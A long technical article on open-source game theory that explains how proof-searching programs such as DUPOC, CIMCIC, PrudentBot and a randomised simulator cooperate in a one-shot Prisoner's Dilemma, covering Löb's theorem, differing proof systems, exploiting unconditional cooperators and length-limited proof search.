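DUPOC tries to prove equivalent statements against its own copy and against εGFB. Against its copy, it cooperates if PA proves that DUPOC cooperates. Against εGFB, it cooperates if PA proves that εGFB is certain to cooperate, and εGFB is certain to cooperate exactly when DUPOC cooperates. In both games, then, DUPOC's action depends on whether PA proves a statement that is equivalent to its own provability. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether such statements are provable, and Löb proved his theorem to answer that question.

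CIMCIC's two games match in the same way. In both, it needs a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The opponent is an identical program in one game and εGFB, which copies what CIMCIC does, in the other.

The comparison fails for programs that read the opponent's text. CwC cooperates with a real copy of itself and defects against εGFB, which imitates CwC's actions but has different text.

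### Proofs about a program that flips coins

The proofs about εGFB omit a definition of what it means for εGFB to cooperate. Unlike DUPOC, which is deterministic, εGFB may cooperate in one run and defect in another, even when it reads the same code. A statement such as "εGFB cooperates with DUPOC" therefore needs a precise meaning before PA can prove it.

Oesterheld solves this by treating the coin flips as part of the input. Before the game, someone flips a coin infinitely many times and records the results as a string of zeros and ones. εGFB reads this string along with its opponent's code and makes no random choices of its own. In the version used here, εGFB cooperates outright if the first n bits of the string are all 0.

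For a fixed string, εGFB is an ordinary deterministic program. "εGFB cooperates with DUPOC" now means that it does so for every string.

When εGFB plays a deterministic opponent, only the first n bits of its infinite string matter, so PA can describe the game even though PA is about whole numbers and an infinite string is not one. With n = 7, for example, there are 128 possible beginnings. εGFB cooperates outright for one of them and copies its opponent for the other 127. A proof in PA that εGFB cooperates if DUPOC does has to cover only these two cases.

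The same method handles probabilities. Against DefectBot, εGFB defects for 127 of the 128 beginnings, so PA can prove by counting that it defects with probability 127/128. It is harder to prove, for example, that two εGFBs stop with probability 1, because there is no fixed number of bits within which they must stop, but Oesterheld's proofs do not need this fact.

Under this definition, DUPOC defects against an opponent that defects for even one beginning in 128. Critch and colleagues describe a more tolerant version with a probability q as a parameter. If it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects. Löb's theorem shows that when two copies play each other, each cooperates with probability q. The probability that both cooperate is at least 2q−1, or q² if their random choices are independent. For q = 0.95,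 these values are 0.9 and 0.9025.

But the designers would have to agree on q. Suppose one chooses 0.95 and the other 0.9. The second program never cooperates with probability higher than 0.9, so the first cannot prove that it reaches 0.95, and defects. The second program then has no proof that the first cooperates, and defects too. Ordinary DUPOC would defect against both. With εGFB, two designers can choose different values of ε and their programs will still cooperate with certainty.

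### Different proof systems

Designers who work separately might also choose different axioms for their programs' proof searches. One might use PA and another a stronger system, such as PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

Barasz and colleagues show that two DUPOCs can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different systems. This works if Löb's theorem holds for some shared system, both programs' systems can prove everything it proves, and it can verify that they can. Suppose the shared system is PA. If there were a PA proof that both programs cooperate, each program would find a copy of it in its own system and cooperate. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem the PA proof exists and both programs cooperate.

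Critch and colleagues require that the shared system can at least express numbers and computable functions, derive new statements from old ones, and reason about those derivations. They warn that programs without these abilities may not behave as the theorems predict.

The two systems may even contradict each other. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one system is PA+1 and the other is PA plus the false axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. By Gödel's theorem, adding this axiom does not create a contradiction if PA is consistent. Both systems include PA, so the two DUPOCs cooperate.

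The false axiom still leaves its designer open to exploitation. Suppose an opponent cooperates if PA contains a contradiction and otherwise defects. This opponent always defects, but the false axiom implies that it cooperates. A DUPOC that relies on the axiom would therefore cooperate and earn 0, while the opponent would earn 4. The two DUPOCs are compatible but not in equilibrium, because the other designer could earn more by submitting this opponent instead.

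A designer who submits εGFB does not have to choose a proof system. DUPOC can prove what it needs about εGFB in PA or any stronger system, because the proof uses only εGFB's short code and DUPOC's own definition.

On AXRP, Filan raised the opposite danger, that a program might use a system so strong that others have difficulty proving things about it. This does not prevent cooperation between two DUPOCs. If a program finds a proof in a very strong system, PA can still check that the search succeeded, as it can for any finished computation. The strong system becomes a problem when another program has to prove that the search fails.

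DUPOC, for example, defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. A proof that DUPOC defects must therefore establish that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom. If DUPOC searched for proofs in PA+1 instead, the proof that it defects would need PA+2.

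Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBots. The simplest is DUPOC with one more condition: it cooperates only if PA is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Since PA is consistent, the extra condition never changes what the program does. Yet ordinary DUPOC defects against it, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot prove that the WaitFairBot cooperates. Since DUPOC defects, PA has no proof that it cooperates, and the WaitFairBot defects too.

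A DUPOC that searches in PA+1 cooperates with this WaitFairBot, but other WaitFairBots require the consistency of PA+1, PA+2 or a stronger system. Barasz and colleagues state that if a program in a broad class that includes DUPOC defects against DefectBot, it does not reach mutual cooperation with any WaitFairBot beyond some point in the series.

Few designers would add such a condition on purpose, but a reasonable precaution can also cause a mismatch. PrudentBot, a stricter relative of DUPOC, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and it searches for that second proof in PA+1. If its opponent is a DUPOC that searches in PA, PrudentBot finds the proof and the two cooperate. If the other designer chose PA+1 for DUPOC, the proof would need PA+2, so PrudentBot does not find it and both defect.

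## Programs that defect against unconditional cooperators

DUPOC, CIMCIC and εGFB all cooperate with CooperateBot and earn 3. CIMCIC's conditional is easy to prove here because its second half is always true. Each of the three could have earned 4 by defecting, since CooperateBot cooperates regardless.

CwC does earn 4 against CooperateBot, but only because it defects against every text except its own. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that earns 4 here and still cooperates as robustly as DUPOC. Their solution, PrudentBot, adds a second condition to DUPOC's:

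```
PrudentBot:
  if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot,
    and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot,
    cooperate
  otherwise, defect
```

The first condition is the same one DUPOC uses, so PrudentBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and no program earns more than 3 against PrudentBot. CooperateBot meets the first condition but fails the second, because it also cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and earns 4, while CooperateBot earns 0.

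### Why the test involves a third program

Barasz and colleagues prove that some indirect way of deciding how to treat an opponent, such as asking what it would do against DefectBot, is unavoidable.

Suppose that a program X, like DUPOC and CIMCIC, decides only by what PA can prove about how X and its opponent act towards each other. If X and DUPOC cooperate with each other, then X also cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because DUPOC cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, and PA can then also prove that DUPOC's search succeeds, and so that DUPOC cooperates with X. PA can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since X takes nothing else into account, it must treat the two opponents alike.

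To tell DUPOC from CooperateBot, a program has to consider how each plays against a third program. DefectBot is a simple choice, because DUPOC defects against it and CooperateBot cooperates with it.

### Why the test needs PA+1

PA+1 can prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot, because the proof relies on PA's consistency. If PrudentBot searched for both of its proofs in PA, it would never find this proof about DUPOC, and the two programs would defect against each other. Two copies of this variant would also defect against each other, since PrudentBot too defects against DefectBot because a search in PA fails.

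With PA+1 in the second condition, PrudentBot and DUPOC cooperate. Let P be the statement that PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC, and D the statement that DUPOC cooperates with PrudentBot. PA proves both of these lines:

```
1. □P → D     definition of DUPOC
2. □D → P     definition of PrudentBot, whose second search succeeds
```

These have the same form as the first two lines of the Löbian circle for two DUPOCs, and the rest of that proof applies unchanged. Line 2 holds even though PA cannot prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot. PA only has to prove that PA+1 proves it, which it can do by checking the PA+1 proof line by line. The same argument shows that two PrudentBots cooperate.

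The second search can also use a much stronger system than PA+1. Barasz and colleagues note that this lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming less safe, since the first condition alone protects it from exploitation. For example, PrudentBot can cooperate with a DUPOC that searches in PA+1 if PrudentBot's second search uses PA+2 or above.

The choice also matters when two people write PrudentBot separately. Suppose one uses PA for the first search and PA+1 for the second, and the other uses PA+1 and PA+2. The first program would have to prove in PA+1 that the other defects against DefectBot. That proof requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove, so both programs defect. If the first designer had used PA+100 for the second search, both would have cooperated. A designer who does not know what others will choose should therefore look for cooperation in a weak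 system and for defection against DefectBot in a strong one.

### PrudentBot against CIMCIC

Oesterheld proves that PrudentBot and CIMCIC also cooperate. PA can never prove that CIMCIC defects, even against DefectBot, but CIMCIC passes the second test because PA+1 can prove that it defects against DefectBot, as follows.

Suppose that CIMCIC cooperated with DefectBot. It must then have found a PA proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates with DefectBot, then DefectBot cooperates with CIMCIC". PA could prove that CIMCIC cooperates by listing the steps of its successful search, and could then derive that DefectBot cooperates. But PA also proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 has an axiom stating that PA is consistent, so it proves that CIMCIC defects.

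Now let M be the statement that CIMCIC cooperates with PrudentBot, and P the statement that PrudentBot cooperates with CIMCIC. PA proves:

```
1. □M → P     definition of PrudentBot, whose second search succeeds
2. □P → M     definition of CIMCIC
```

Line 2 holds because adding one step to a proof of P gives a proof of "if M, then P", the conditional that CIMCIC searches for. Oesterheld combines the two lines and applies Löb's theorem to show that both programs cooperate. A shorter proof resembles the one for DUPOC and CIMCIC. PA proves M → □M, because it can check a successful search. Together with line 1, this gives M → P, so CIMCIC cooperates, and PrudentBot then finds the proof it needs.

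### The clash with εGFB

PrudentBot's second condition makes it defect against εGFB, a simulator. εGFB cooperates outright with probability ε against every opponent, including DefectBot, so PA+1 cannot prove that εGFB is certain to defect against DefectBot. εGFB copies PrudentBot's defection unless it cooperates outright. Only the naive program, whose ε is zero, would pass PrudentBot's test, but εGFB needs a positive ε to avoid an endless loop.

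Oesterheld repairs this by replacing certainty with a threshold θ (theta), which the designer chooses:

```
PBθ:
  if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PBθ,
    and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot
    with probability at least θ,
    cooperate
  otherwise, defect
```

The original PrudentBot is the case θ = 1.

εGFB defects against DefectBot with probability 1−ε. If θ is at most 1−ε, εGFB passes the test. Here PA would do just as well as PA+1, because εGFB runs DefectBot instead of searching for a proof about it, and so there is no failed search to account for. Once the second condition holds, PBθ behaves like DUPOC, and the proof that DUPOC and εGFB cooperate applies. If θ is greater than 1−ε, the statement that PBθ needs is false, and PBθ defects. (The wording of Oesterheld's proposition puts the borderline case θ = 1−ε among the failures, but its proof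 and his main theorem correctly count it as cooperation.)

For example, an εGFB with ε = 0.05 defects against DefectBot 95 per cent of the time. It does well against a PrudentBot that demands 90 per cent and badly against one that demands 99 per cent:

| | PBθ | εGFB | PBθ earns | εGFB earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **θ = 0.9** | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| **θ = 0.99** | defects | cooperates 5% of the time | 1.15 | 0.95 |

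In the second row, PBθ earns 4 with probability 0.05 and 1 with probability 0.95, which averages 1.15. εGFB earns 0 and 1 with the same probabilities. The stricter threshold lowers the average payoff of PrudentBot's designer by 1.85 and gives no extra protection against εGFB, which always cooperates with a program that cooperates with it.

A designer can set θ quite low and still gain from defecting against CooperateBot, which fails the test for any θ above zero because it never defects against DefectBot. Any program that ignores its opponent also fails, on PrudentBot's first condition if it ever defects and on the second if it never does. Even at a low θ, the only programs that pass are those that cooperate more often with PrudentBot than with DefectBot.

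If an εGFB's ε is at most 2/3, no program can earn more than 3 against it, and it defects against DefectBot at least a third of the time. A PrudentBot with θ = 1/3 is therefore compatible with every such εGFB. Two PrudentBots do not need similar thresholds to be compatible, because each always defects against DefectBot.

### Four compatible programs

Oesterheld combines these results with earlier ones into a single theorem. If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1−ε, then any two programs chosen from DUPOC, CIMCIC, PBθ and εGFB, including two copies of the same program, cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium.

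Six of the pairs are mixed. Critch and colleagues had already proved that DUPOC and CIMCIC cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues had proved that DUPOC and PrudentBot do. Oesterheld added the other four.

With CwC added, the program in each row earns the following against the program in each column:

| | CwC | DUPOC | CIMCIC | PBθ | εGFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CwC** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1+3ε |
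| **DUPOC** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **CIMCIC** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **PBθ** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **εGFB** | 1−ε | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With ε = 0.05, CwC earns 1.15 against εGFB, which earns 0.95, the same as when εGFB met the overly strict PrudentBot.

The theorem assumes that the proof searches have no length limit. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a length-limited PrudentBot as an open problem.

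### Is it wise to exploit CooperateBot?

PrudentBot and DUPOC have identical rows in the table, so the table gives a designer no reason to prefer PrudentBot. The two programs differ against CooperateBot, where PrudentBot gets an extra 1 by defecting, and people disagree about whether a program should do this.

Barasz and colleagues think that some readers treat CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally, too much like a person when they feel that a program ought to return its trust. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a larger outbreak. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to thank the virus for staying mild. They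 add that it would be different if the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, in which case one might negotiate with it.

LaVictoire, one of the paper's authors, made the same point when he announced the paper on the forum LessWrong. He argued that any natural phenomenon that does not predict a program's actions is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and he did not want programs making "concessions to rocks" that happened not to fall on them. He allowed an exception for designers who care enough about the other party's welfare to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it. Defecting is then a mistake, but the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

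Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. A DefectBot earns 4 from each CooperateBot it meets, but only 1 from a DUPOC or a PrudentBot. Whether prudence raises a program's average score depends on how common each program is.

However, exploiting CooperateBot can lower a program's score if other programs react to it. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 3 against TrollBot, and PrudentBot earns 1. They use this example to show that no program does best against every opponent, since someone can always write a program that punishes a particular choice. But they do not expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, because nobody has an obvious reason to submit one.

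On AXRP, Oesterheld described a situation in which a player would have a reason to punish the exploitation of CooperateBot. The player writes a whole list of programs and picks one at random to submit:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| **Level 0** | always (this is CooperateBot) |
| **Level 1** | if the opponent cooperates with level 0 |
| **Level 2** | if the opponent cooperates with level 1 |
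| **Level 3** | if the opponent cooperates with level 2, and so on |

Suppose the list has ten programs, each equally likely. DUPOC cooperates with level 0, so level 1 cooperates with DUPOC. PA can prove this, so DUPOC cooperates with level 1 too, and the same reasoning continues up the list. DUPOC earns 3 against each program. PrudentBot defects against level 0 and earns 4, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects in return, so level 2 also defects, and so on up to level 9. PrudentBot earns 4 once and 1 nine times, an average of 1.3.

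A list of ten can still be exploited. No program checks how the opponent treats level 9, so an opponent that defects against level 9 alone would average 3.1. The player can avoid this with an endless list, in which level 0 has probability ε and each later level is 1−ε times as likely as the one before. An opponent that defects against one level gains 1 at that level but loses 3 at the next. If ε is at most 2/3, no opponent averages more than 3.

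This is the same limit as for εGFB, and Oesterheld noted that the two schemes are similar. εGFB makes its random choices while it runs, whereas here the player makes them before submitting a program. PrudentBot averages 1+3ε against the endless list, the same as DefectBot earns against εGFB.

The right way to treat CooperateBot depends on who wrote it. If the designer knew the theory, Oesterheld would suspect that other programs were checking how their opponents treat CooperateBot. If the author had only thought about the game for ten minutes, Oesterheld would assume that the program was a mistake and that no other program was simulating how its opponents treat it, so he would try to exploit it.

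Filan was uneasy about making so much depend on this distinction. Most things are not strategic players, but it is hard to tell which ones are. The designers of a water bottle, for instance, thought about how people would use it. A program could first check whether a strategic designer wrote its opponent, then play εGFB if so and DefectBot if not. But separate authors would write this check differently, and if one got it wrong, two programs that would otherwise have cooperated could defect. The extra code would also make it harder for proof-searching opponents to prove what the program does.

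### The wrong counterfactual

Even a designer who wants to exploit unconditional cooperators may doubt that PrudentBot identifies them correctly. The designer wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected, but PrudentBot checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, which is a different program. On AXRP, Filan called this "the wrong counterfactual". Oesterheld agreed and described the test as a hack that catches only particular kinds of CooperateBot.

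It is easy to write a program that evades the test:

```
Guarded CooperateBot:
  if the opponent is DefectBot, defect
  otherwise, cooperate
```

PrudentBot can prove that this program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, so it cooperates and earns 3. It could have earned 4 by defecting, because the program would have cooperated regardless. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out more generally that an opponent can always recognise a test that uses a program as simple as DefectBot, and can behave differently in the real game. PrudentBot does no worse than DUPOC, but anyone who has heard of PrudentBot can protect a CooperateBot from it by adding one line.

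The test can also fail in the other direction, by rejecting a program that does respond to defection. A PrudentBot with θ = 0.99 rejects CooperateBot, but it also rejects an εGFB with ε = 0.05.

In the interview, Oesterheld and Filan considered a more direct test. A program could first search for a proof that "if I defect, the opponent cooperates", and defect if it finds one. Otherwise it would look for a reason to cooperate, as DUPOC or CIMCIC does. This program would defect against CooperateBot, but it seemed that it would cooperate with its own copy, because two copies always act alike, so one cannot defect while the other cooperates.

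Oesterheld then remembered that to prove that the program cooperates, an opponent would have to prove that the program's first search fails, and such proofs run into incompleteness. PA can never prove that the program cooperates with anyone. If it did, it could also prove "if I defect, the opponent cooperates", because it could prove the first half false. The program would then find that proof and defect, so PA would have proved something false. DUPOC cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does, so DUPOC always defects against this program. This agrees with the result of Barasz and colleagues, because the direct test does not involve a third program.

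The problem is different for programs that simulate their opponents, such as εGFB. It can run its opponent with εGFB's own code as input, but Filan could not see how it would run the opponent on "a version of me that defects". Using DefectBot as the input would test the opponent's response to a different program, and changing the simulated action in the computer's memory seemed to him a hack that might not give the right answer. Oesterheld thought the question would make more sense in a game where programs can run each other but cannot read each other's code. A program could then replace each of the opponent's calls to it with a fixed action and see what the opponent does.

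The problem is easier in a repeated game. Tit for tat also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but a player who suspects that the opponent cooperates regardless of what the player does can defect once, say in round 20, and see whether the opponent responds. This test is impossible in a single play because there is no later round in which to see a response.

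## What changes when proof search has a length limit

The results so far about DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot assume a search through infinitely many proofs. A real program has to stop somewhere, so its designer gives it a proof budget k, the greatest length of proof that it searches through, counted in characters:

```
DUPOC(k):
  if PA has a proof of at most k characters
    that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k), cooperate
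  otherwise, defect
```

If the length limit k is too small, the program misses proofs that exist. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When k is ten characters, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. It finds a proof and defects when k is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages.

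With a tiny budget, DUPOC errs in the other direction and defects against everything, even CooperateBot. A length limit can stop DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot from cooperating in some cases, but it cannot make them exploitable, because at any budget they cooperate only after finding a proof.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

The proof that two DUPOCs cooperate relies on Löb's theorem, which puts no limit on the length of a proof. Andrew Critch proved a version with a limit in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. It concerns a statement P(k) about a number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If □ₙP means that P has a proof of at most n characters, the theorem is:

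```
If PA proves, for every k, that □ₙP(k) → P(k), where n = f(k),
then PA proves P(k) for every k above some threshold.
```

The user of the theorem chooses f, which can be any computable function that meets the theorem's conditions. For DUPOC, f(k) is k. DUPOC(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters, so PA can prove the assumption from DUPOC's code. Two copies therefore cooperate if k is large enough.

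The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than the work needed to check a proof whose length is proportional to log k. The logarithm appears because writing k takes about log k characters (20 binary digits for a million, 30 for a billion). A single proof of fixed length can cover every large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only the characters needed to write k. So when k is large, the proof DUPOC(k) searches for is far shorter than k.

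Critch's proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but tracks proof lengths. The self-referring sentence Ψ becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then P(k)". A proof of that length, together with a second proof that checks it, has to fit within f(k). PA then proves Ψ for all large k in a single proof. The proof for each particular k is about log k characters long and has to fit within g(k). If f grows fast enough, some g satisfies both limits.

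The theorem does not give the threshold, and Critch and colleagues list working out such lengths as an open problem. The length of the proof is also a poor guide to the time needed to find it. Their example code tries every string of characters, shorter ones first. With 100 different characters there are 10²⁰ strings of length ten, and a computer checking a billion per second would need over 3,000 years to check them all. The theorem does not depend on the search order, though, and if both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second.

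### Programs with different budgets

Two people who write DUPOC separately will probably choose different budgets. Critch deals with this through a fairness criterion, which gives each program an allowance on top of its budget. The allowance G depends on the length of the opponent's code:

```
A program A with budget k is G-fair if PA proves:
  if there is a proof of at most
    k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters
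    that the opponent cooperates with A,
  then A cooperates with the opponent.
```

A DUPOC that searches up to this higher limit is G-fair. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it can defect even when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates.

Critch proves that for any two G-fair programs there is a threshold r such that they cooperate whenever both budgets exceed r, however unequal the budgets are. The theorem has three conditions:

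- For large k, checking a proof whose length is proportional to log k takes far fewer than k characters.
- The function f grows faster than that checking cost but more slowly than k.
- G is an increasing function, and G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ) for code of length ℓ.

Critch expects the work of checking a proof to be proportional to its length in practical proof systems. In that case, f(k) = (log₂ k)² meets the second condition and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² meets the third. Against an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, each program would search for proofs up to seven million characters longer than its basic budget allows.

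The allowance is there for extreme cases. Suppose one DUPOC has a budget of a million characters and the other has a budget so large that writing it down takes two million digits. The second program's code contains that number, so the statement the first program has to prove about its opponent is longer than a million characters. The allowance solves this because it grows with the length of the opponent's code.

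Programs whose budgets differ less can cooperate without an allowance. This result appears in neither paper, but it follows from Critch's theorem. Take DUPOC(k) and DUPOC(2k), and let P(k) be the statement that both cooperate. If P(k) had a proof of at most k/2 characters, a few more lines would turn it into the proof that each program searches for, and both would cooperate. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k/2. Critch and colleagues use the same step to prove that DUPOC(k) and CIMCIC(k) cooperate.

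However, the threshold r depends on both programs, so a designer who has not seen the other program cannot work out whether a budget is large enough and can only choose a generous one.

### A proof system and a computer check

Critch and colleagues list the properties that a proof system must have, such as being able to check a proof with work proportional to its length. Duclaux and colleagues instead define a specific system, S, and prove that it meets the theorem's requirements. S is PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. This symmetry helps to settle what DUPOC does against CUPOD. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, with numbers written in binary.

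For S they prove that the work needed to check a proof of length ℓ is at most about ℓ¹⁶, a weaker bound than the one Critch and colleagues assumed. This is enough, because the argument only requires checking proofs whose lengths are around log k or a power of it. But the bound does not suggest a practical length limit. Even ignoring constant factors, k does not permanently exceed the sixteenth power of its logarithm until it has about 33 digits. The programs may work with a much smaller limit than this bound guarantees.

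Duclaux and colleagues formalized all of this in Lean, in about 159,000 lines, of which 96,000 prove the bound on checking. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every step regardless of who wrote it. To trust the results, a reader has to accept ten definitions. Lean checks proofs about what the programs' searches would find rather than running the searches, which would take far too long.

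The analysis covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with its own copy. Every program that searches for proofs has the same length limit k. The Lean proofs settle 69 pairs for all sufficiently large k. Among these, two DUPOCs cooperate, two CIMCICs cooperate, and a DUPOC and a CIMCIC cooperate with each other. The other nine pairs, which all include DUPOC or CIMCIC, are undecided because their outcomes depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be.

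### Proving that a search fails

One undecided pair is DUPOC and CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD's. Against DUPOC that statement is false, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates. DUPOC should cooperate too if it can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But to do that, it has to prove, in at most k characters, that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing.

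To verify that a search fails, one has to rule out every proof within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues use a self-contradicting program to show that this cannot always fit within the same budget:

```
AntiBot(k):
  if S has a proof of at most k characters
    that AntiBot(k) defects against its own copy, cooperate
  otherwise, defect
```

Suppose S has a proof, at most k characters long, that AntiBot(k) defects against its own copy. AntiBot(k) then finds the proof and cooperates, so S has proved something false. If S proves only true statements, there is no such proof, the search fails, and AntiBot(k) defects. It is therefore true that AntiBot(k) defects against its own copy, but S can't prove this within k characters. This means S can't always prove within k characters what a program does after a failed k-character search.

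S can still prove the statement with a longer proof, for example by checking every possible proof of up to k characters and showing that none works. When proof length is unlimited, the corresponding sentence is Gödel's "this sentence has no proof", which has no proof of any length. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes an intermediate version, a sentence stating that it has no proof of at most m characters.

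The AntiBot example shows that some failures need a longer proof, but not that CupodTrollBot's failure does, because CupodTrollBot does not search for a proof of a statement about itself.

### Consistency up to a given length

As with unlimited search, proving that a search fails involves consistency. If S had a short proof of 0 = 1, a few more lines would extend it to a proof that DUPOC is CUPOD. So to prove that a k-character search for a false statement fails, S must in effect prove that it has no proof of a contradiction up to nearly k characters long. Duclaux and colleagues write Con_S(n) for the statement that no proof in S of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. In each undecided pair, if the relevant search succeeds within k characters, S can prove Con_S(n), for some n slightly less than k, in only slightly more than k characters.

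Nobody knows whether S has such short proofs. If someone showed that it does not, we would know that the relevant search fails in every undecided pair.

The proof that two DUPOCs cooperate avoids this problem because one general proof covers all large budgets. Consistency has no such general proof. As *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* explains, a single proof of Con(n) for all n would give a proof of each Con(n) in about log n characters, which is shorter than the known minimum. This argument is another way to derive Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

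For PA itself, *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives the known bounds. Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε characters for some ε above zero (unrelated to the ε in εGFB). Pavel Pudlák proved that it has at most some fixed power of n. These bounds are far apart. If n is a million, a proof of √n characters would have 1,000, well within a length limit of a million. A proof of n² characters would have a trillion, which is far over that limit.

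Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives much tighter bounds for certain theories with finitely many axioms, provided the proof system allows an object to be named once it has been shown to exist. The shortest proof then has at least about n/(log n)² characters and at most a constant times n. In such a system, whether the proof fits within n characters could depend on a constant factor, and therefore on details such as how one counts symbols. PA has infinitely many axioms, so these bounds do not settle the question for S.

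### PrudentBot with a length limit

PrudentBot depends on failed searches more than the other programs do, because it must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. When the opponent is DUPOC, CIMCIC or a copy of PrudentBot, this requires proving that the opponent's own proof search fails.

Duclaux and colleagues settle the open question of whether a length-limited PrudentBot exists by constructing one. It searches for both of its proofs in S, with the same budget k for each. The table compares it with the unlimited version:

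| Opponent | Unlimited search | Limited search, if the second proof is too long | Limited search, if the second proof fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | PrudentBot defects, opponent cooperates | the same | the same |
| **DUPOC** | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate |
| **CIMCIC** | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate |
| **Its own copy** | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate |

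The limited version still exploits CooperateBot, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues worked out its results against fourteen opponents, including that copy, and found none that it certainly cooperates with. For their main results on other programs, they assume that the relevant proofs exceed the length limit, but they call this a convention, and none of their theorems depends on it.

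Two designers who both choose PrudentBot each earn 3 if proof search is unlimited. With a shared search budget and a single proof system, each earns either 3 or 1, and no theorem establishes which.

### A larger budget or a stronger system

Duclaux and colleagues point out that the unlimited PrudentBot avoids the problem by using PA+1 for its second search, whereas a version with budgets has "only a larger budget". They do not work out what a larger budget would achieve, so the rest of this subsection is a sketch and not a published result.

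Suppose PrudentBot keeps the budget k for its first search and has a larger budget K for its second. If Pudlák's upper limit for PA also holds for S, setting K to some power of k is enough for PrudentBot to prove that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot. But DUPOC must prove in at most k characters that PrudentBot cooperates, which requires proving that PrudentBot's second search succeeds. Checking PrudentBot's long proof line by line might take more than k characters. DUPOC could avoid this if S had one general proof that the second search succeeds for every k, since applying it to a particular k would take only about log k characters. Such a proof seems likely to exist, because the upper limit comes from an explicit method for constructing the proofs, but someone would have to verify this for S.

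The second budget must also be large enough for the opponent's budget, which another designer chose. Friedman's lower limit means that no fixed K is enough for every DUPOC. So a DUPOC designer who chooses an enormous budget to be safe makes it harder for PrudentBot to cooperate.

Raising K does not make PrudentBot harder to reason about. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot as soon as its first search fails, so another PrudentBot only has to prove that the k-character search fails. A designer should therefore keep the first budget moderate and make the second large, just as the unlimited PrudentBot does best with a weak proof system for its first search and a strong one for its second.

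Running the second search in a stronger system, S+1, looks better still. S+1 is S with the added axiom that S is consistent. This axiom rules out contradictions of every length, so a single proof in S+1 shows that DUPOC defects against DefectBot whatever DUPOC's length limit. Applying that proof to DUPOC(n) adds only about log n characters, so PrudentBot can find it within an ordinary length limit, and S can check it easily. With the second condition met, Critch's theorem applies to PrudentBot and DUPOC just as it does to two DUPOCs. The same reasoning works when PrudentBot's opponent is CIMCIC or another PrudentBot.

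If this is right, PrudentBot's results are undecided because Duclaux and colleagues use S for every search, not because of the length limit alone. It would also support the 2014 claim by Barasz and colleagues that all their theorems would hold for length-limited programs "with the right parameters". Critch and colleagues were less sure that existing logic was adequate for this.

### εGFB against programs with budgets

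εGFB is not in Duclaux and colleagues' library, whose programs make no random choices. Oesterheld proved that it cooperates with the three proof searchers, but only for unlimited searches. The arguments below adapt those proofs to limited ones and are likewise unpublished. They treat εGFB's coin flips as part of its input, as before.

Let E(k) be the statement that εGFB cooperates with DUPOC(k) regardless of the coin flips. The two programs' definitions imply □ₖE(k) → E(k), just as they did without the limit, and Critch's theorem replaces Löb's. For a particular large k, the proof of E(k) takes a fixed number of characters plus about log k, so DUPOC(k) finds it and both programs cooperate.

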